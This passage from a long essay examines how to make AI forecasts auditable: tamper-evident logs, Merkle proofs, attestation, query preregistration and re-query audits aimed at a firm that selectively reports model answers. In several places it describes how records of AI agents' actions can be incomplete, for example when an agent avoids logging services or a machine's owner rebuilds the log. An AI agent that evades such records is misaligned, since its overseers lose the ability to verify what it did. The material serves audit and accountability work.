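3. **Gather the hashes in a Merkle tree**, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. The tree combines neighbouring entries, H(368, 741) = 645 and H(228, 114) = 566, and then combines the results. The number at the top, H(645, 566) = 257, is the root.
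4. **Sign and publish the root**, along with the number of entries and the time.

If the firm later changes its second answer from 47 to 67, that entry's hash becomes 881. The chain then ends in 927 instead of 147, and the root becomes 637 instead of 257. Anyone who kept the published root will notice the change.

A log can use a chain, a tree or both. The prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses only a chain, and its checking program replays the chain from a fixed starting value and reports where the first mismatch occurs. This check requires all the entries. With a tree, a reader can check one entry without seeing the others.

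An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. The firm gives investors its fourth query, the answer of 70 per cent and two hashes, 228 and 645. The investors calculate H(4, 70) = 114, H(228, 114) = 566 and H(645, 566) = 257, which matches the root. The proof grows slowly with the log, and for 10,000 entries it takes 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports the same size for PunkGo, a program that logs what AI agents do on a personal computer.

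A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one without changing it. If the firm published a root after its first two queries, that root was 645. The firm now supplies the number 566, and investors check that H(645, 566) = 257. Once the first root is public, the firm can no longer drop or rewrite its first two answers. (Logs of other sizes may need a few more hashes.)

### Why an intact log can be incomplete

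Suppose the firm also tried a fifth wording, got 28 per cent and never logged it. The root is still 257, and every inclusion and consistency proof still works, because the fifth answer was never part of any calculation. The firm could also try all its wordings first and then build a log from the answers it likes. Publishing a root stops the firm from changing its entries afterwards, but the firm can still leave out any answer before it publishes.

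Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this in general form for organisations that keep records of their own AI agents. The proof starts with a case in which a claim such as "a person approved every external email" is true. The second case adds one unapproved email, which the organisation leaves out of its records. The records are the same in both cases, so an auditor who reads only those records has to reach the same verdict in both, and confirming the claim would be wrong in the second case. Signatures, hash chains and copies of the root held by outsiders don't help, because they cover only the entries the organisation submitted. The same argument applies to a query log, with a hidden query in place of the unapproved email.

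An auditor can confirm that a log is complete only with evidence that rules out unrecorded actions. One way to get that evidence is from a record kept by someone other than the audited party, at a point every action has to pass through. In one of Zhao's invented examples, an agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the mail gateway shows four. For queries, the AI provider's servers could serve as the gateway. A single query in the provider's record that is missing from the firm's log would disprove the firm's claim to have logged everything. Confirming the claim is harder, because it requires a record that no query can bypass. Zhao also cites an experiment in which a hash chain over an agent system's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the system caught all of them.

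A gap in a firm's query log doesn't prove bad faith, because entries can go missing by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that a log silently lost 9.66 per cent of its records when two processes wrote to it at the same time, and 31.32 per cent when eight did. A firm that tests many wordings in parallel could lose some of its records in the same way.

Readers may also not receive every matching entry in the log. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each online service an AI agent uses should sign a receipt and put it in a public log. If the log holds twenty matching receipts and its operator returns only ten, those ten still pass every check. The operator may be hiding the rest, the search index may not cover them, or the reader may be searching the wrong log. Figuera suggests that the operator could sign a statement that the search results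 are complete, readers could download the whole log, or services could send each receipt to several independent logs. These remedies help readers find what the logs contain, but an agent that avoids the participating services still leaves no receipts.

### Branches and deletions in a chat

A single chain is a poor fit for a chat, because users can go back, edit a question or ask for a new answer. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, designed a system for this called Verifiable Conversation Transcript. It treats each question and its answer as one node and computes the node's hash as

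Hash(parent ‖ question ‖ answer ‖ model settings ‖ attached files ‖ time),

where ‖ joins the pieces together and the parent is the hash of the preceding node. If the user regenerates an answer, the new node gets the same parent as the old one. The history forks, and both versions stay in it. An edited question creates a branch in the same way. This is useful against steering, because an asker who keeps pressing "regenerate" until the number looks good leaves a branch for each attempt.

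The last hash of every branch goes into a Merkle tree for the conversation. The roots of all the conversation trees go into a second tree for the account, and both the user and the provider sign its root. One signed root therefore covers every branch of every conversation in that account.

When a user deletes a conversation, the system replaces its root with a hash of a deletion label, the old root, and the time of deletion. The provider can erase the text, but the hash stays. A reader with access to the account's records would learn that a conversation once existed and when the user deleted it, but not what it was about. Anyone who kept a copy could check it against the old root.

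The security data takes up little storage space when the texts are long. Xing and colleagues tested an account with 20 conversations and 100 question-and-answer pairs, each with about 21 kilobytes of text. The security data took up 20,896 bytes, or 0.9 per cent of the 2.30 megabytes of text. The share is higher for short texts because the security data stays the same size. With placeholder text of about 41 bytes per pair, the security data was three times as large as the text. A tram query of 1,500 tokens is roughly 6,000 bytes, so the overhead would be about 3.5 per cent. Adding a pair with realistic text took about 9 milliseconds, not counting the time taken by the network or the model.

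The system's sharing feature is less helpful to investors. A user selects some pairs, the provider puts them into a new chain, and both sign it. The recipient can detect any later change to the selection. The new chain deliberately has no link to the unselected pairs, which protects privacy but also lets the firm share its 70 per cent answer with two valid signatures and no sign of the other 49. Investors would need access to the whole account, or at least a certified count of its entries.

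The user signs each update after the answer arrives, so they could try to withhold their signature if the answer is unwelcome. To keep the log complete, the provider would have to record the query and answer anyway.

### Checking which model answered

A log entry must also correctly identify the model that produced the answer. One approach, called remote attestation, uses a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates code and data even from the computer's operator. When the environment starts, the chip hashes the software loaded into it and signs the result with a key that outsiders can trace to the manufacturer. They can then compare the hash with that of the approved software.

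*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a way to audit public agencies that use a language model to help score grant proposals. An agency may want to keep its model and scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. In this design, each evaluation produces a signed and timestamped bundle containing a hash of the submitted file, a hash of the cleaned-up text that went to the model, the measurements of the model and scoring rules, and the output. The cleaning step looks for hidden instructions, such as white text on a white background, and records what it finds. An auditor can check that the agency used the declared model and rules, didn't alter the proposal and didn't change the score afterwards. Bicakci stresses that none of this proves the score is fair or scientifically correct.

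Grant evaluations are easier to audit than an open question about a tram line. The agency uses a fixed prompt template, which leaves it little choice of framing, and an auditor who knows how many proposals came in can expect one bundle for each. For the tram line, nobody has a list of expected queries to compare with the bundles. But the agency could still evaluate the same grant proposal five times and file the bundle it liked best. To rule this out, the hardware would have to number the runs with a counter that the agency can't reset.

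*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check the model without special hardware for running it. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model. An auditor sends requests that look like any other user's, and afterwards asks the provider to prove how it produced the answers. Because the same model can give slightly different results on different runs, the proof measures how far the model's scores for possible next tokens are from those of an ideal full-precision version, rather than requiring an exact match. A cheaper substitute produces larger differences.

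The audit needs surprisingly few requests. In the paper's example, the provider cheats on 10 per cent of answers, and the test recognises only 1 per cent of the bad ones but never flags a good one. Each audited request then has a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the provider. For a 95 per cent chance overall, the auditor needs

N = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

requests, however many the provider serves in total. The prototype reduced the speed of the service by about 1 per cent.

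Guo and colleagues assume that the provider cheats to save money, does so on at least 10 per cent of queries and can't recognise the auditor. Their method wouldn't protect investors from a provider that swapped the model for one favoured customer. If the swap affected one query in a million, even a perfect test on 3,000 random queries would have a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to let a provider prove each response while keeping its weights secret. The proof checks random samples of the computation against the committed model. With the default settings, however, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in an answer and still pass. The probability in a 500-token forecast takes up only a token or two, so the provider could change the number investors care about. Stricter settings would narrow this gap but take longer. Even with the defaults,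 a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took 450 seconds on a graphics processor.

These methods can hold a provider to its committed model without making the weights public, but they don't stop the asker from trying many wordings. If the firm tried 50 wordings on the right model, all 50 answers would pass.

### Queries made somewhere else

Even a perfect log of one account misses queries that the firm makes through other accounts. To connect the accounts, the provider would have to check its users' identities and know who works for whom, including subsidiaries and consultants. Everyone else could no longer ask anonymously, for instance about an illness or a dispute with an employer. The firm could still pay an outsider to ask, but each extra account would require another person, which would cost far more than the 0.7 cents for a query.

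The firm could also query the same committed model through another provider, since several may offer it. Requiring every query to pass through a single access point would close this gap. However, the operator would then hold a record of everyone's questions, which would attract hackers and lawyers, and could decide who may use the model and at what price. Alternatively, all the providers could write to one shared log, but they have little reason to do so at present. Figuera says that no service has adopted the proposed receipts, and regards the lack of an incentive as the most fundamental limitation.

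If the firm runs public weights on its own computer, logging software there wouldn't reassure investors. PunkGo, for example, records every action that an agent takes through it, but Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the machine can stop the program and rebuild the tree. The software can therefore protect an owner from an agent, but it doesn't protect outsiders from the owner. To stop the firm from running its own copy, the developer would have to keep the weights at the single access point from the start, because nobody can recall copies already in circulation. Researchers couldn't then study the model freely.

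None of these conditions stops the firm from practising on a similar model. In the earlier example, the typical answer is 0.20 and framings shift the log-odds with a standard deviation σ of 0.5. Suppose the firm tries 100 framings on another model and submits the best one to the committed model. If the two models' framing shifts have correlation r, the expected gain on the committed model is r·σ·m₁₀₀. With an illustrative r of 0.6, the firm can expect an answer of 0.35. Trying ten framings on the committed model would have achieved the same, but here that model's complete log contains only one query. Closing this gap would mean logging queries to every model that responds to wording in a similar way, which would include most language models.

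### Logging contents or only a count

A log with full contents is the most useful to investors. They could compare the reported 70 per cent with the other 49 answers, see how the wording changed and read the attached documents. But it would also expose the firm's private documents.

Storing only hashes avoids some of this. Figuera's receipts contain hashes of the input and output instead of the texts, so each receipt takes less than half a kilobyte, however long the exchange was. But a hash hides a text only if nobody can guess the text. There are 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100, so a competitor who knew the exact wording could hash every possible answer and see which one matched. The firm can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it and keeping that number secret.

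A firm could also disclose only the number of queries in its log. In the persuasion models, a known count can restore some of a reported answer's credibility. But as with a bill, the total is informative only if the firm uses a separate account for the forecast. Otherwise somebody would have to read the queries to pick out the relevant ones, which disclosing only the count was meant to avoid.

The number of queries also doesn't show how the firm searched. The log's contents would show a step-by-step search like the one that found the best of 1,024 framings, because in such a search the firm changes one choice per query and keeps the change if the answer rises.

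The firm could combine the two by publishing the root and the count immediately and keeping the entries sealed. In a dispute, an auditor could open the entries and check them against the root. The firm would have committed to the entries before it knew which would matter. For the independent record, Zhao recommends storing only the fields needed to check the claim, with limits on who can see them and for how long. A certified count of queries from one account needs only the account, the model, the period and the number.

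Even a complete log with full contents would not reveal documents that the firm left out of its queries, such as the groundwater report.

### The EU's logging duty

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists three purposes the logs must support: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and monitoring its operation by the organisations that use it.

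This duty does not apply yet. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, it starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment that postponed them entered into force six days before that date, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason the original timetable was too burdensome.

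A general-purpose model that answers a construction firm's question about a tram line would not normally count as a high-risk system. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't require askers to disclose their queries to readers or to explain why they reported one answer and not another. Zhao notes more broadly that the article requires logging but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs and errors also miss failures in how people work with a system, such as unclear roles or poor oversight.

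Article 12 specifies minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces against a database. These logs must record the period of each use, the database searched and the people who verified the result, but they must include input data only for searches that led to a match. That may be sensible for protecting the privacy of people the system didn't identify, but a query log with the same rule would leave out the unsuccessful attempts that investors need to know about.

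## Registering queries before the answer can be known

A complete log requires somebody other than the firm to see every query. Query registration instead tries to make hidden queries useless. The firm publishes its query, or a rule that will generate it, before anyone can know the answer. It then runs the query and reports the result, whatever it is.

Ordinary preregistration works because the data don't exist yet, but a committed model that is open to queries can be queried before anything is registered. The construction firm can try fifty wordings of its tram question on Monday, register the best one on Tuesday and run it officially on Wednesday. The reported query will match the registration word for word and the registration date will be genuine, even though the firm had already seen the answer.

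### A timestamp doesn't show that a query is untried

PCI Registered Reports, a platform that reviews study plans before the results are known, grades each plan by how well it rules out an early look at the data. At level 6, the data don't exist yet. At level 5, they exist but the authors can prove they have had no access to them, and at level 4 the authors can only say they haven't accessed them. Level 1 is for authors who have seen the data but not yet run the planned analysis. The platform rejects plans from authors who already know the outcome.

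The firm can get an answer from the model in seconds and tell nobody. If it claims level 6 on the grounds that an answer doesn't exist until somebody asks for it, it is therefore only making a level 4 promise. To reach level 5, it would need proof that it had never asked the model the question, and such proof is as hard to get as a complete log.

*How to Crack Pre-registration* (Yamada, 2018) calls preregistering after the results are known "PARKing". Yamada thinks journals have no way to detect it, partly because researchers can forge the dates on their data files. Ikeda, Xu and colleagues (2019) showed that preregistration still leaves room for abuse by using eight questionable practices to get support for an ad hoc hypothesis in a preregistered study. Yamada expected such tricks to be easiest for well-funded laboratories, because they involve throwing away a lot of data. But when a query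 to an AI predictor costs 0.7 cents, anyone can afford to discard many results.

In *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), the physicist Jun-qiang Lu had an AI agent test ideas from physics on language models that were already public. The predictions went into a public code repository first. Two of the pilot experiments then ran and produced verdicts within about 15 minutes. Lu calls the timestamp on the predictions "a record, not a gate". It would reveal any later change to a prediction, but someone could just as easily run a 15-minute experiment before registering.

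Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a registration form on which researchers state how many prompts they have already tried, which models they tested and whether the results shaped their hypotheses. They also confirm that they haven't started collecting data. Vaccaro accepts that people can lie on the form but thinks a written statement makes lying riskier. An early version of *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* questioned the benefit of preregistering experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need registration more, because cost no longer limits the search. This is a good argument for limiting the search, but it doesn't show that registration can limit it.

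Registration might help even if nobody enforces it. *Pre-registration and private experimentation*, by Schnakenberg, Montgomery and Little, models a sender who announces a plan but can ignore it. When hidden testing is at its worst, the sender does better by limiting its own freedom somewhat, and the announcement helps both sides settle on that outcome. But the announcement can only select among outcomes that were already possible. If tests are free, Felgenhauer and Schulte's model has no outcome in which the sender persuades anyone, so an unenforced registration probably wouldn't help the firm.

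### Running the registered query on the next model

Thomas and colleagues restore the missing condition by using a future model. The researcher develops a procedure on current models, with as many trials as they like, then registers it with a list of eligible future models. They run it on the first eligible model that comes out. Nobody can have tried the procedure on that model before registration, because it didn't exist yet.

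The registration has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new model qualifies. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming model families and setting criteria such as a price limit or a minimum benchmark score. The researcher also states in advance how to treat invalid answers and when to move on to the next model. Otherwise they could reject any model whose results they disliked.

The evidence comes from the team's experiment with peer reviews and food diaries, in which about 73 per cent of false effects failed to carry over to the next model. The samples were small. The effect failed to carry over in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (95 per cent confidence interval 54 to 88 per cent) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (58 to 84 per cent). These intervals are probably too narrow, because many of the cases share a model or a similar prompt.

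Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. The previous model, GPT 5.4, had produced seven false effects. Grok 4.20 repeated only one of these, but it produced four others in cases where GPT 5.4 had produced none. The protocol stops a researcher from choosing such errors, but it doesn't make the next model accurate.

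A dishonest researcher could register whichever configuration gave the strongest false effect on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often in the past. With either choice, at least 60 per cent of false effects failed to carry over. A researcher could also restrict the list of models to one company's, hoping that they resemble each other. For each of the four companies, at least half of the false effects failed to carry over, though some of those figures rest on very few cases.

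A protocol that made every effect disappear would also block the false ones, so the team checked whether true effects survived. They resampled the diaries so that the second day had fewer calories in 55 to 95 per cent of pairs. The next model detected these effects again about as often as the original model did on a fresh sample.

The main weakness is the use of fixed thresholds instead of p-values: 3 per cent of reviews labelled as AI-generated, and 53 per cent of diary pairs. With 100 pairs, a one-sided test becomes significant only at 59 per cent. Only two diary results reached that level, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and neither configuration reached it again on the next model. The diary task therefore provides little evidence about strong effects that a researcher could have published.

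Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited an average of 14.5 days for a new model, with a median of 10.3. The longest gap between releases was 49 days, over the winter. Waiting without registering isn't enough, because a researcher could search the new model for a false effect. Four of the six models released after the team registered its experiment still produced at least one false effect.

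### Why a committed predictor can't simply be replaced

This protocol suits researchers who use a model as a measuring instrument and would accept a different one. The tram investors may want the committed model itself, perhaps because it has a long record of forecasts that they can check. The next model has no such record and may have been trained on newer documents. If the registered wording gave 60 per cent on the old model and gives 30 on the new one, the firm could have picked a flattering wording, or the project could have since got into trouble.

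The protocol also makes the question public while the next model is still in training, so a developer with an interest in the tram line could influence the answer. The firm could avoid this by publishing only a hash of its query and revealing the text once the model is released.

Practice on the old model would also still pay off to the extent that the new one responds to wording in a similar way.

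Several methods make practice less useful while keeping the committed model. They adapt ideas from other settings, and the tram figures are illustrative calculations, not results from tests on predictors.

### Registering many framings and reporting them all

Vaccaro's form requires researchers who test several prompts to list them all in advance and report every result. Without this rule, they could hide conflicting results, as a simulation in the same paper shows. The simulation tested, in 2,430 ways, whether language models are prone to anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull an estimate towards it. The results ranged from strong anchoring to the opposite effect. A researcher could have reported only three models that agreed and presented them as a check on one another.

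Registering 20 framings and reporting their average answer doesn't prevent selection if the firm can choose the framings, because it can try 1,000 first and register the 20 with the highest answers. The top 2 per cent of a bell curve lie on average 2.42 standard deviations above the mean. In the earlier example, where the typical answer is 0.20, this gives about 0.46. That is almost as high as the best of 100 framings, and it looks more trustworthy because 20 wordings agree. Thomas and colleagues criticise robustness checks because the researcher can choose those too.

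It would help if the firm didn't write the framings itself. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* recommends variations that the researcher only partly controls, such as its back-translated prompts. It also used GPT-4 to write ten new versions of a question about price rises, and ten more that should make people answer differently. The firm could do the same, but it could keep generating sets until it found one it liked.

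### Drawing the framing by lot

A public lottery would give the firm no say in which framing it uses. Suppose it registers the ten two-way choices from the earlier example, which give 1,024 framings, and agrees to use next Saturday's six-digit lottery number to pick one. The number turns out to be 738,291. Dividing it by 1,024 leaves a remainder of 1,011, or 1111110011 in binary. The firm therefore takes the second option for every choice except the seventh and eighth, where it takes the first.

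The firm may already know all 1,024 answers, but this doesn't help it if it can't influence the draw. The answer will still be 0.20 on average, as if the firm had never practised. About a third of the time, a single draw will give an answer outside 0.13 to 0.29. Drawing 25 framings and averaging their log-odds narrows that range to 0.18 to 0.22 and costs about 18 cents.

Someone still has to check the list, because if all ten choices are between two flattering phrases, every draw will be flattering. Including opposites, such as asking whether the line will open on time and whether it will be late, makes it harder to slant the list this way. The documents should not be chosen at random, because a draw that omitted the groundwater report would give the model worse evidence.

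A firm that knows every answer will know whether it wants to go ahead as soon as the lottery number appears. If it can quietly drop a bad draw and register again the next week, it will reach about 0.35 after ten weeks.

### Letting someone else word the question

Yamada suggests that journals should choose outside laboratories to run registered experiments, without telling them whose experiment it is. Letting researchers pick the laboratory could create a conflict of interest. For a forecast, an investors' association could appoint someone to word the question. That person wouldn't see any answers beforehand, and the firm wouldn't see the wording until the answer was public.

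An hour of a specialist's time costs much more than a thousand queries. That cost is useful here because it would discourage the firm from commissioning ten wordings to get one it likes. Yamada, however, treats the cost of outside work as a problem and suggests that universities or funding agencies could pay.

Neither a lottery nor an independent author prevents the firm from choosing a convenient question. Even if the question were worded neutrally, the firm could ask about one section of the line instead of the whole route. To prevent this, the independent author would need the authority to change the subject, or investors would have to decide what they want to know before the firm offers them a forecast. The firm would still supply any private documents.

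### Asking before the model opens, or before the evidence exists

A developer could fix a model's weights, publish their hash and wait two weeks before opening the model to queries. Anyone could register questions during that time. On opening day, the developer would run all of them and publish the answers. This is close to ordinary preregistration, and it fixes the weights before the questions, as commitment requires.

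Registering queries in advance would work only for questions people think of in time. If the firm plans its brochure a year later, the model will have been available for months. The developer's staff and early testers would also have had early access, and the firm could still practise on an older model from the same company.

One could also register a query about evidence that doesn't exist yet. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, the political economist Andrew Hall proposes something similar for prediction markets, where people bet on future events and sometimes disagree about what happened. For example, more than $6 million had been traded on Venezuela's presidential election when the government declared one winner and observers alleged fraud. Under Hall's proposal, a language model would settle such disputes. The market's creator would fix the exact model version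 and prompt at the start and record them on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, where traders could read them before betting.

The firm could likewise register a query in January that will include whatever the rail safety regulator publishes in June. It can't know the answer in January, because it doesn't know what the report will say, and it can't leave the report out later. But it could test its wording on invented reports, some good and some bad, and register the framing that gave the highest answers for both kinds. It would therefore make sense to choose the framing by lottery as well.

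The firm would also have to use a source it can't influence. Hall mentions a bet on control of territory in Ukraine that depended on an online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the outcome. A contractor's schedule would be much easier for the firm to influence than a regulator's report.

### Duplicate registrations and registrations that nobody reads

All of these schemes fail if the firm can register many queries and mention only one. Yamada calls this "overissuing". If 73 per cent of false effects fail to carry over to the next model, a firm that secretly registers five has a 79 per cent chance that at least one will carry over, assuming the effects are independent.

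Thomas and colleagues point out that AsPredicted, a registration website, flags and blocks near-duplicates. The Open Science Framework, another registry, makes every registration public after a period of secrecy. Blocking near-duplicates would be harder for queries, because two queries can be worded quite differently and still mean the same thing. The firm could also register through a consultant.

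A public register organised by question would be more useful, because anyone who looked up the tram line would find all the registrations about it, including those without a reported answer. Lu keeps a similar catalogue. Nobody may delete failed ideas from it, and 17 of its 18 finished studies had negative results. If authors withdraw a plan that PCI Registered Reports has accepted, the platform publishes the plan and the reason. It also counts a study as withdrawn if the authors miss an agreed deadline by six months and stop replying. A similar rule would let investors treat the firm's silence about a registered query as a bad sign.

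Somebody also has to compare the registration with the report. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3 per cent of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. Other research it reviews found that departures from registered plans are common and often undisclosed. The paper describes a tool, also called RegCheck, for making the comparison easier. The user chooses what to compare, such as sample size or main outcome. The software finds the relevant passages in both documents, and a language model assesses whether they agree. The user is shown the exact passages and can check the assessment. Cummins and colleagues were still evaluating the tool's accuracy in July 2026.

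If a registration contains the full text of a query, ordinary software can compare it with the published one character by character. A tool like RegCheck would be more useful for rules written in prose, such as "attach the regulator's latest report". But its verdict is also a language model's answer to a query, so it too can depend on wording. Cummins and colleagues standardise the prompts partly for this reason, and cite a study in which adding or removing a colon changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

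### When registration encourages faking

Preregistration can also make things worse. Felgenhauer (2021), in *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration*, models a researcher who needs one positive result to get a claim published. Without preregistration, the researcher can secretly run any number of experiments, but preregistration limits them to one. In both cases they can also fake a positive result, though doing so lowers their payoff.

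In the main example, the claim is equally likely to be true or false, and an experiment gives the right result 80 per cent of the time. Publishing a true claim is worth 1 to the researcher, and publishing a false one is worth 0.7. An experiment costs 0.15 and faking a result costs 0.75. Felgenhauer's formulas give the following values, where the value of another experiment assumes that the researcher stops after it.

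| Negative results so far | Chance that the claim is true | Value of another experiment | Value of faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.320 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.122 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.029 | −0.032 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.0002 | −0.045 |
| 4 | 0.4% | −0.007 | −0.049 |

Without preregistration, the researcher prefers running another experiment to faking, and gives up after four negative results because the claim is by then almost certainly false and neither option is worthwhile. With preregistration, the researcher can't run another experiment after the first negative result. Faking is then worth 0.010 and giving up is worth nothing, so the researcher fakes.

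Felgenhauer measures publication quality by giving the journal 1 for publishing a true claim, −1 for publishing a false one and 0 for publishing nothing. A true claim gets published unless all four experiments fail, and a false one gets published if at least one experiment is wrong. The average quality without preregistration is therefore

0.5 × (1 − 0.2⁴) − 0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁴) = 0.204.

With preregistration, the researcher always gets a positive result. True and false claims get published equally often, and quality falls to 0.

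The example is sensitive to the cost of faking, which it sets at 0.75. If that cost were above 0.76, the researcher would give up after one negative result, and preregistration would raise the quality to 0.30. Signed model outputs could raise the cost enough to have this effect for queries, because the firm can't forge the provider's signature on an answer and a rerun could expose a fake.

Registration can also do less harm when tests are cheap. In Felgenhauer's example, a researcher whose experiments cost less than 0.14 would never give up, so the quality would be 0 even without preregistration. A query costs the firm a tiny fraction of what it hopes to gain. By this reasoning, registration with signed answers could only help, but Felgenhauer's model assumes that errors are independent, which they aren't when one predictor answers every query.

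The improvement also depends on the registered query being the firm's first. Felgenhauer recommends making secret trials before registration expensive, but a trial on an already open model costs less than a cent. The firm can also fake the evidence it supplies. If its registered query falsely states that the tunnel is finished, the provider will still sign the answer, and a rerun will confirm that the model gave it.

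## Detecting selective reporting by asking again

Registration works only if the firm agrees to it in advance. Investors who have only a published forecast need a check that works afterwards, without the firm's help. Statisticians have such checks for published studies, but these require many results, and the investors have one number. However, anyone with access to a committed model can ask it again, which allows a test that outsiders can seldom run on a study.

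### What p-curves and funnel plots need

A p-curve is the distribution of the statistically significant p-values in a set of independent findings. Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons introduced it in *P-Curve* (2014) to judge whether selective reporting alone could explain such a set. If there is no real effect, every p-value is equally likely, so the curve is flat. Real effects produce more values near 0.01 than near 0.04. Simonsohn and colleagues suspect that p-hackers usually stop as soon as they get below 0.05, which would produce a cluster of values just under that threshold.

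Their main test divides each significant p-value by 0.05, which spreads the values evenly between 0 and 1 if there is no effect and no p-hacking. It then uses Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of these values and multiplies the sum by −2. For p-values of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.04, the result is 14.71, and chance alone would produce one at least that high about 2 per cent of the time. When the test's authors compared two sets of 20 psychology experiments from the same journal, the significant p-values were concentrated towards 0.05 in the set that reported results only after adjusting for another variable. They were concentrated towards 0 in the set without obvious signs of p-hacking.

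P-hacking can be hard to detect even with many p-values. Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2022), in *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking*, found that researchers who stop once they reach a significance threshold are easier to catch than those who run several analyses and report the lowest p-value. According to *Detecting p-hacking* (2019), tests that look for a rising p-curve have no power when researchers search across independent tests. For example, suppose there is no effect and each researcher reports the lowest of 100 independent p-values. About 93 per cent of the significant results will be below 0.025, so the p-curve will look like strong evidence of real effects.

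A funnel plot graphs study results against study size or precision. *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses* (Sterne, Sutton and colleagues, 2011) explains that small studies have more sampling error, so their results scatter widely at the bottom of the graph, while large studies' results cluster at the top. If no studies are missing, the points normally form a symmetrical upside-down funnel. A gap where small, unfavourable studies should be may mean that nobody published them, but it can also have other causes. For instance, the small early trials may have mostly enrolled high-risk patients, who benefited more.

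Sterne and colleagues advise against testing for funnel plot asymmetry when there are fewer than ten studies or when the studies are all of similar size. Judging the plot by eye is no better. *Quantifying the risk of error when interpreting funnel plots* found that, with ten or fewer studies, even the greatest possible asymmetry on one measure could be due to chance.

These methods don't work on the firm's forecast of 0.47. It isn't a p-value, so no theory predicts how often an honest query would return 0.47 or more, and it has no sample size to plot it against. Collecting a hundred of the firm's forecasts wouldn't solve this, because the honest answers would depend on the projects. For a single article, Simonsohn and colleagues recommend repeating at least one of its studies. But repeating a query exactly will usually return the same selected answer, so the reader has to vary the framing.

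### How a re-query audit works

In a re-query audit, someone other than the original asker asks the same model the question in many framings and compares the answers with the reported one. The procedure is borrowed from Monte Carlo tests, which compare an observed result with randomly generated ones. The forecast figures below are calculations, not results from audits of real predictors.

1. The auditor fixes a list of reasonable framings, and how likely each is to be drawn, before seeing how the model answers them.
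2. The auditor draws m framings at random and puts each to the committed model once, with the same documents and settings as the reported query.
3. The auditor counts b, the number of answers at least as high as the reported one.
4. The p-value is p = (1 + b)/(m + 1).

If the firm drew one framing from the same list and asked once, its answer is one of m + 1 random draws. It is equally likely to have any rank among them, so p will be 0.05 or less at most 5 per cent of the time.

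*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that using b/m instead produces too many false alarms. With m = 20, b/m is at most 0.05 when b is 0 or 1. An honest firm has a 2 in 21 chance of this, or 9.5 per cent instead of the intended 5. b/m can also give a p-value of zero, which would mean that an honest query could never have produced the answer. Phipson and Smyth calculate that a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random comparisons each would produce about 30 such zeros even if no gene had an effect. An organisation that audited 30,000 honest forecasts in the same way would wrongly conclude that about 30 of them could not have come from honest queries.

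In the earlier example, with a typical answer of 0.20 and a σ of 0.5 in log-odds, only about one framing in 176 gives 0.47 or more. An audit with 99 framings costs 69 cents and will most likely produce no answer that high, which gives p = 0.01.

Language models tend to answer in round numbers, so ties are common. The auditor counts them in the firm's favour, which makes the audit more lenient. The auditor also has to decide in advance whether the firm would prefer a high or a low answer. This is easy for a firm seeking investors, but if the firm could prefer either, the auditor has to split the 5 per cent between high and low answers. The chance of catching a firm that kept the best of 10 answers then falls from about 40 to 22 per cent.

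### How much steering an audit catches

A large audit flags any answer above the 95th percentile of the model's answers. The chance that the best of n independent framings is above that percentile is 1 − 0.95^n. Smaller audits are slightly less likely to flag it because they estimate the percentile less precisely. The table gives the chance that p is 0.05 or less when the firm draws from the same framings as the auditor.

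| Framings the firm tried | Audit with 19 framings (13 cents) | Audit with 99 framings (69 cents) | Audit with 999 framings ($7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 10 | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| 100 | 84% | 97% | 99% |

The auditor doesn't need to know how many queries the firm made or how it searched, because the audit compares the reported answer with those from random framings. If the firm found the best of the 1,024 framings by changing one choice at a time, an audit with 99 framings would almost always give p = 0.01 or 0.02. The audit can even catch some firms whose complete log contains a single query, such as those that first practised on a similar model. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.6, a large audit would flag the firm's answer a little over 40 per cent of the time.

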